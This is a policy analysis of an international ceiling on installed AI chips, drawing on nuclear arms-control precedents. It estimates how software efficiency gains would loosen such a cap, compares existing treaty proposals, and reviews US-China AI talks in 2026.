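In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had produced either one.

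In the test-ban debate, opponents assumed the conditions that would make cheating easiest and supporters assumed those that would make it hardest, and both could cite real science. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same dispute over limits on AI. His example is a duty to announce large training runs, which he regards as a weaker agreement than a cap. Science can establish what instruments can detect and how often they give false alarms, but governments still have to decide how large a violation inspectors must be able to catch, how likely they must be to catch it and how quickly.

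In such a debate, a supporter of the treaty could correctly say that the 50,000 hidden chips are worth 5%, and an opponent could correctly say that they allow a training run 170 times over the limit. Daley warns that some demands for better verification would be attempts to kill the agreement, and that the advantage lies with whoever can present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification has failed.

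He also describes a trap in which inspections that reassure one side reveal the other's secrets, so the inspected side restricts access. Less access leaves more doubt, opponents at home use the doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI makes this worse because it can extract more from the same data, including data that inspectors stored years earlier.

A plain count of chips is less exposed to this problem than most kinds of AI verification. Inspectors need locations, models and serial numbers, and there is a precedent for sharing locations: the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their nuclear forces under the START I treaty of 1991. A map of a country's chips would still show how much computing it could mobilise in a crisis, and perhaps which sites work for its armed forces. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need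 to learn much more, including what the chips are doing. Governments would therefore find a training limit the hardest addition to accept, even though it is the one that would make a tolerant count safe.

Daley suggests that both sides test their methods together before their positions harden, and measure what secrets each method reveals as well as what it detects. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, and chip inspectors would have to work much faster.

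In 1963 negotiators settled for a partial nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground. A chip treaty could likewise count only data-centre chips in clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors could check most of that with existing methods. This would suit a training limit of 10^26 FLOP or more, as long as nobody combined several smaller clusters for one run, but it would be far too loose for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

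## What a ceiling on installed chips would and would not limit

Suppose the United States and China each agreed to keep no more than a million H100-equivalents, and inspectors could count the chips in large data centres well enough to verify this. The main attraction of such a ceiling is that it limits training and inference together, so nobody has to find out what the chips are doing.

A million chips, each sustaining 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^28 a year. A country limited to that many chips has to do all its AI work within that total. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy the whole stock for 29 days, or half of it for 58, and those chips could not run copies in the meantime. Inspectors can let each government decide how to divide its chips between training and running copies, because more of one means less of the other.

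The ceiling would also stop training runs from growing at their usual pace. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If a country at the ceiling started with a run of 10^27 FLOP and kept to that pace, then within about 20 months a single run would occupy all its chips for a full year.

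The number of copies is harder to limit. A ceiling caps the total peak speed of a country's chips, but better software can use more of that peak and need fewer operations per token, so the same chips can run more copies.

### How fast a fixed stock gains copies

Suppose the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed stock of chips can do *g*^*t* times as much of that task. If *g* is 3, then after three years a country that stayed at its million chips could run as many equally able copies as 27 million chips could have run at the start.

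The best direct measurement of *g* comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a benchmark on each model from archived token prices and records of how many tokens the model used. For models on the frontier of cost and performance, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

Only part of that fall in price came from gains that a ceiling on chips would not limit. Some of it came from cheaper chips, which don't help a country that may not install more of them, and some from companies accepting lower profits. To remove the effect of lower profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models with published weights, which sell for close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a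 year and came from better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled that measurement with three estimates based on training and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The range matters more than the central estimate because errors in a yearly rate compound.

| Compute needed for a task falls each year by a factor of | Copies on the same chips after three years |
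|---|---|
| 1.5 (Tadepalli, low end) | 3.5 times as many |
| 2.5 (Tadepalli, pooled estimate) | 16 times |
| 3 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 27 times |
| 7.5 (Tadepalli, high end) | 430 times |

The rate also differs by task. In the price data, the cost of reaching the highest scores on a graduate-level science test fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. Those declines partly reflect cheaper chips and thinner profits, but they suggest that a ceiling on chips would loosen fastest for the most demanding work.

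If a treaty also limits training, it matters how fast the training compute needed for a given performance is falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate that it halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, and Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure, based on how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier one. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of that post, a reader objects that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. That seems right about Llama, which took eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. The reader concedes that the first model to reach a level is often wasteful and that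 its successors need much less compute. If a treaty froze the size of the largest training runs, that fast catch-up would still happen below the limit.

All these rates are for a fixed task, but developers rarely keep the task fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. If compute per task rose threefold a year for three years, a fixed stock of chips could run only a twenty-seventh as many copies of the newest model. A ceiling therefore would not determine whether the same million chips ran 27 times as many copies of today's model or a twenty-seventh as many of a much better one.

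How much these software gains matter depends on the purpose of the ceiling. If it is meant to keep two rivals level, gains that reach both of them cancel out, since 27 times as many copies on each side leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio then depends on how far one side's software is ahead. With equal chips and a lead of seven months, the leader would run 1.9 times as many copies at threefold annual gains, and between 1.3 and 3.2 times as many over Tadepalli's range. If the ceiling is meant to limit the total amount of AI labour in the world, because of what that labour could do to cyber defence or the pace of AI research, the gains do not cancel, and the same ceiling allows more AI labour every year.

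### Whether a ceiling would slow the gains

Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so a ceiling might also slow efficiency gains. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the original experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

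Many of the 36 improvements needed very little computing power. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 used almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

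Barnett concluded that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have done the same. His caps apply to each research group, while a national ceiling of a million H100-equivalents would allow 125,000 groups to have eight chips each.

The study underestimates how much compute research needs. It counts the experiments in the published paper but not the failed ones that came before or the later tests on large models, and it omits discoveries that closed laboratories kept to themselves. The requirements are also growing. The hardware used for a typical improvement has become about 2.1 times as fast each year, and on that trend the median would reach around 1,000 H100s by 2028, which is still a thousandth of the ceiling.

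These results are compatible with laboratories being short of chips for experiments, because a method that takes little compute to invent can take a lot to confirm at scale. If ten times the compute makes research five times faster, as the Google DeepMind researcher guessed, a laboratory whose chips stay constant when they would have grown fourfold works at about 38% of the speed it would have reached. A ceiling would probably slow efficiency gains by a similar factor without stopping them.

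Tadepalli goes further by asking whether AI progress could still accelerate if both the chips and the number of human researchers were fixed, so his model happens to describe a country under a ceiling. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output it produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks. He writes that on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency gains act like population growth for automated researchers. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress.

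Progress therefore accelerates only if both improve fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. For efficiency, the test is whether a doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles efficiency. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff at the leading laboratories:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The two rates are in logarithmic units per year (0.92 corresponds to a 2.5-fold gain). Each doubling of effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain the process. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45. When he drew the inputs at random from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws.

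Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. His model also leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments and training, which the ceiling would make scarce, so it probably overstates the chance of acceleration under a treaty. Still, the model is a reason not to assume that the rate will stay at threefold a year. Under a ceiling, the rate could fall because experiments are scarce, or rise because model copies do more of the research.

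### Launchers and warheads

Nuclear arms control began with a limit that loosened in a similar way. SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of American and Soviet strategic ballistic missile launchers in 1972. Each side could count the other's launch silos by satellite, without inspectors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites this freeze as a precedent for an AI treaty. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would cause human extinction.

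The agreement did not limit what each missile carried. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers, and when the agreement came into force it was already replacing 550 of its single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which could send three warheads to three different targets. By 1975 the number of launchers was the same, and they carried 2,154 warheads:

550 × 3 + 504 × 1 = 2,154

Meanwhile, the American navy was fitting its submarines with missiles that carried about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union followed in the second half of the decade. Its largest missile, the SS-18, eventually carried ten warheads, and each missile still counted as one launcher.

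The United States and the Soviet Union took almost twenty years to move the limit to the total number of warheads, which was what mattered. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, capped the number of missiles with several warheads and how many warheads each type of missile could carry. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

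A ceiling on chips would not limit how many copies each chip runs, just as a ceiling on missile launchers does not limit how many warheads each missile carries. The problem is mostly worse for AI. The Americans had to build and install new missiles over five years, and flight tests showed the other side roughly how many warheads a new missile could release. A developer can install software that runs more copies per chip on every suitable chip within days, with nothing to see from outside. The weight a missile can lift also limits how many warheads it can carry. Each token likewise takes some minimum of computation, which limits how many copies a chip can run, but nobody knows how far today's models are above that minimum.

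Negotiators also can't simply follow START I and limit what matters directly, in this case the number of copies, because inspectors could count them only by looking inside the data centres.

### What existing proposals count

Few proposals would limit the whole stock of chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that calls for a ban on superintelligence, would instead limit individual AI systems. It proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, including training. It also proposes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system may compute while it runs. By the essay's conversion, 10^18 FLOP/s is roughly 1,000 H100s, so the second cap would allow a single system about 100,000 of them.

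The essay's appendixes define what counts as one system by tracing causes. The total for an output includes every computation that could have changed it, back to the last point where a person made a significant contribution. The running rate is the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. A distilled model's total also includes the training of the larger model it came from, so a developer can't get under the cap by training a very large model and releasing a smaller one distilled from it.

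Under this definition, a hundred thousand copies answering separate customers are separate systems, and a country may run as many of them as it likes. If the copies share notes and write one program together, the cap applies to their combined computation. On the earlier example of 23 copies per H100, one such team could have about 2.3 million members, and a country with 12 million H100-equivalents could run 120 teams of that size. Aguirre's caps would therefore restrain the largest and fastest single systems, which is what he cares about, but would do almost nothing about one country having six times as many copies as another.

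The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of MIRI counts every sizeable group of chips but doesn't cap the total. Existing chips stay, factories can keep making new ones under supervision, and inspectors check that nobody uses them for forbidden training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The version on the book's website sets a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Owners could run any number of copies of today's models. Scher and colleagues defend this as a compromise that preserves the benefits of existing AI. They say that if there were already a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

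The simplest proposal is to limit the construction of data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that the United States and China agree how many gigawatts of additional data centres each may build. It argues that AI which improves itself would depend on massive additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Power is easier to observe than chips, but each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. Better hardware, as well as better software, therefore increases the amount of AI work that can be done within a limit set in gigawatts.

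| Proposal | What it limits | Amount | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computation behind one output; speed of one system | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Limits only copies that work together |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs, and research that improves models | 10^24 FLOP | None for existing models |
| Continuations | Power of new data centres | A number of gigawatts | Limits it until chips or software improve |
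| Ceiling on installed chips | All AI chips | For example, 1 million H100-equivalents | Limits it until software improves |

Better software weakens the ceiling's effect in every row of the table. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will in three years produce what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues add that the size of cluster inspectors have to watch for shrinks at the same rate. Their threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, and If Anyone Builds It explains in its notes that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To limit what a hidden cluster could produce to the same degree, the threshold would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would be looking for single machines.

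### Keeping the limit tight

The obvious remedy is a ceiling that falls on a schedule. If software improves threefold a year, a ceiling of a million chips would have to drop to about 333,000 after one year, 111,000 after two and 37,000 after three to keep the number of copies of a given ability constant. Chips last three to six years, so ordinary wear would not shrink the stock that fast, and both countries would have to remove working chips worth billions of dollars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships each power would scrap, is a precedent. Switching chips off would be cheaper, but their owners could switch them on again in a crisis.

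A schedule for lowering the ceiling also has to assume a rate of software improvement. Suppose the parties choose 2.5-fold a year. If the true rate is 7.5-fold, the number of copies still triples every year, reaching 27 times its starting level after three years. If the true rate is 1.5-fold, the number of copies falls by 40% a year, and after three years each side has little more than a fifth of the copies it meant to keep.

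The parties could instead adjust the ceiling to measured gains in efficiency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for limits on training. An expert panel would meet regularly and lower the limit whenever a model reached an established score on a broad set of tests with less compute than its predecessors needed. For a ceiling on installed chips, the panel would measure the compute needed to run models rather than train them. It could measure this fairly well for published models, but a company or government that had secretly found a way to run models with a tenth of the compute would gain by keeping it out of the tests.

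Someone must also have the authority to act on the panel's findings. In the treaty on the book's website, the head of a new international agency may change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lapses after thirty days unless a council of fifteen states approves it. The United States and China would be unlikely to give an official such power over their whole computing industries. Between two rivals, an automatic schedule has an advantage over a review clause, because the ceiling falls unless both agree to stop it, rather than staying where it is until both agree to lower it.

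Rules on new chips are easier to enforce because so few factories make them. Al Ramiah and colleagues list production quotas among their measures. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, would put stricter controls on chipmaking machines than on chips, because a chip works for a few years and a factory turns out new ones for much longer. A country that joined a treaty, built up its chip industry and then withdrew would be especially dangerous.

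The strictest ceiling would allow no new chips. If chips last four years and a country's stock is spread evenly by age, a quarter of the original stock wears out each year, leaving a quarter after three years. If software improvements triple the number of copies each chip can run every year, that remaining quarter would run 6.75 times as many copies as the full stock did at the start. Real stocks are younger because companies bought most of their chips recently, so they would shrink more slowly at first and the number of copies would rise higher. A milder rule would let owners replace worn-out chips with others of the same total rating. This would prevent better hardware from raising capacity past the ceiling, provided the rating covered memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, but it would not limit software gains.

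Adding a limit on training to the ceiling addresses a different weakness, that one side could get a much better model on the same number of chips. It might also slow the efficiency gains. Some of them come from distilling very large models into small ones, and if nobody may train a larger model, developers eventually run out of better models to distill. Gundlach and colleagues did not separate distillation from other improvements, so it is unknown how much of the threefold rate would disappear.

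MIRI proposes restricting research to cover what a chip ceiling would miss. Its draft would forbid or supervise work on more efficient methods for training and running frontier models, on more efficient AI chips, and on training across scattered or consumer hardware. Agencies would check compliance through interviews, informants and auditors placed in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett's results are the best argument that a ceiling needs such restrictions, and also that they would be hard to enforce, since a group with a handful of chips can still make useful discoveries. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect an idea tested on eight chips than a building full of them, and copies of existing models could be doing the research.

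A treaty that aims only at balance between two countries probably doesn't need a research ban. Under a fixed ceiling on chips and a training limit, the total number of copies would keep growing, but at roughly the same pace on both sides as long as improvements spread. MIRI would still consider this a failure, because it aims to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

### Equal or proportional ceilings

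China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and if the United States had six times as many, it had about 12 million. An equal ceiling of 2 million would require the United States to give up about 10 million and China to give up none, while an equal ceiling of 12 million would freeze the American stock and let China's grow sixfold. In either case the United States would bear nearly all of the burden. In the simple model of a research race in which a rival copies part of the leader's advantage every month, equal compute would eventually reduce the research lead to zero.

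Proportional ceilings have the opposite problem, because they would preserve the American lead. If each side halved its stock of chips, the United States would keep 6 million and China 1 million, a ratio of six to one for as long as the treaty lasted. The naval powers tried proportional ceilings in 1922, when they fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at five to five to three. Japan accepted the ratio, came to resent it and left the system at the end of 1936.

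In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a permanent ratio of this kind, or any other deal that leaves it in second place for good. Writing in October about a wider agreement to slow AI development, they conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides.

Each government will compare a ceiling with the ratio it expects without a treaty, not with today's. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 run from three to one in America's favour, if Washington is permissive and Chinese factories do well, to 17 to one, if Washington is strict and they do badly. A Chinese planner who expects the first would lose by freezing the ratio at six to one, while one who expects the second would gain a great deal. The reverse is true for an American planner. A freeze near the present ratio can therefore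 appeal to both governments only if each is rather pessimistic about its own prospects. A credible threat to cut off chips would make China more pessimistic. Allowing H200 sales to China makes it less so, though it also gives Washington something to take away.

China's view of its prospects has shifted during 2026. In July, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model was within 2.7% of the best American one on Stanford University's index, whereas the gap had been enormous in 2023. It added that countries in that position seldom agree to slow down. By November the gap was reportedly up to nine months. If it keeps widening, a freeze will be more attractive to Beijing than it was in July, and less attractive to Washington.

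Negotiators have sometimes solved this kind of problem by trading one inequality for another. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted this because it led in warheads per missile and in bombers, which the agreement did not count. Many senators still disliked it, and Congress asked that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers. In AI, the United States leads in both chips and models, so China has no comparable advantage to offset a lower ceiling. Any compensation would have to come from outside AI, for example through trade, or come over time.

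Time may be the more promising of the two. The American stock of chips could stay fixed while China's rose in agreed steps to a third of it, then half, and perhaps eventually to parity. China would not be second for good, and the United States would keep its lead through the years in which it expects the lead to matter most. But if the American government believes a short lead in superintelligence could be decisive, it would have little reason to let China approach parity at all. A Chinese government with the same belief would not wait. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, a 2026 guest commentary on export rules in AI Frontiers, argues that American policy should make sure the country's total compute stays ahead, which is the opposite aim to an equal ceiling.

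### The talks of autumn 2026

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI in the autumn of 2026, but their published statements on it contain no limit on chips. On 8 September, with President Xi due in Washington later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The think tank urged the administration to discuss the pace of AI development with Beijing anyway.

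*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at their summit in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. They did not say what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI. Neither passage mentions chips, data centres or training runs.

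The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting, in Shenzhen, to result in the two sides sharing methods for testing models and setting up the alert channel. A fuller text of the same story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that the tests would cover advanced models before release, and that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The leading country would have the same objection to an equal ceiling, which is a much stronger measure.

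After the Shenzhen meeting, the American government said both presidents wanted people to stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Such a rule would affect how armed forces use their model copies, but not how many they have.

The exchange of testing methods is the agenda item closest to what a ceiling would need. If American and Chinese scientists agreed on how to measure what a model can do, they could also agree on how much compute a given capability takes, and therefore on how fast a ceiling should fall. Nobody in either government has publicly proposed using the tests that way.

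The existing numerical limits on chips are American and one-sided, like the allowance of 890,000 H200s for China. In March, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), officials were considering a further cap of 75,000 for each Chinese company, with comparable AMD chips counting toward it. Twelve buyers at that cap would use up the whole allowance. These limits apply to China's imports from American firms, not to the chips Huawei makes or the far larger number that American companies install at home.
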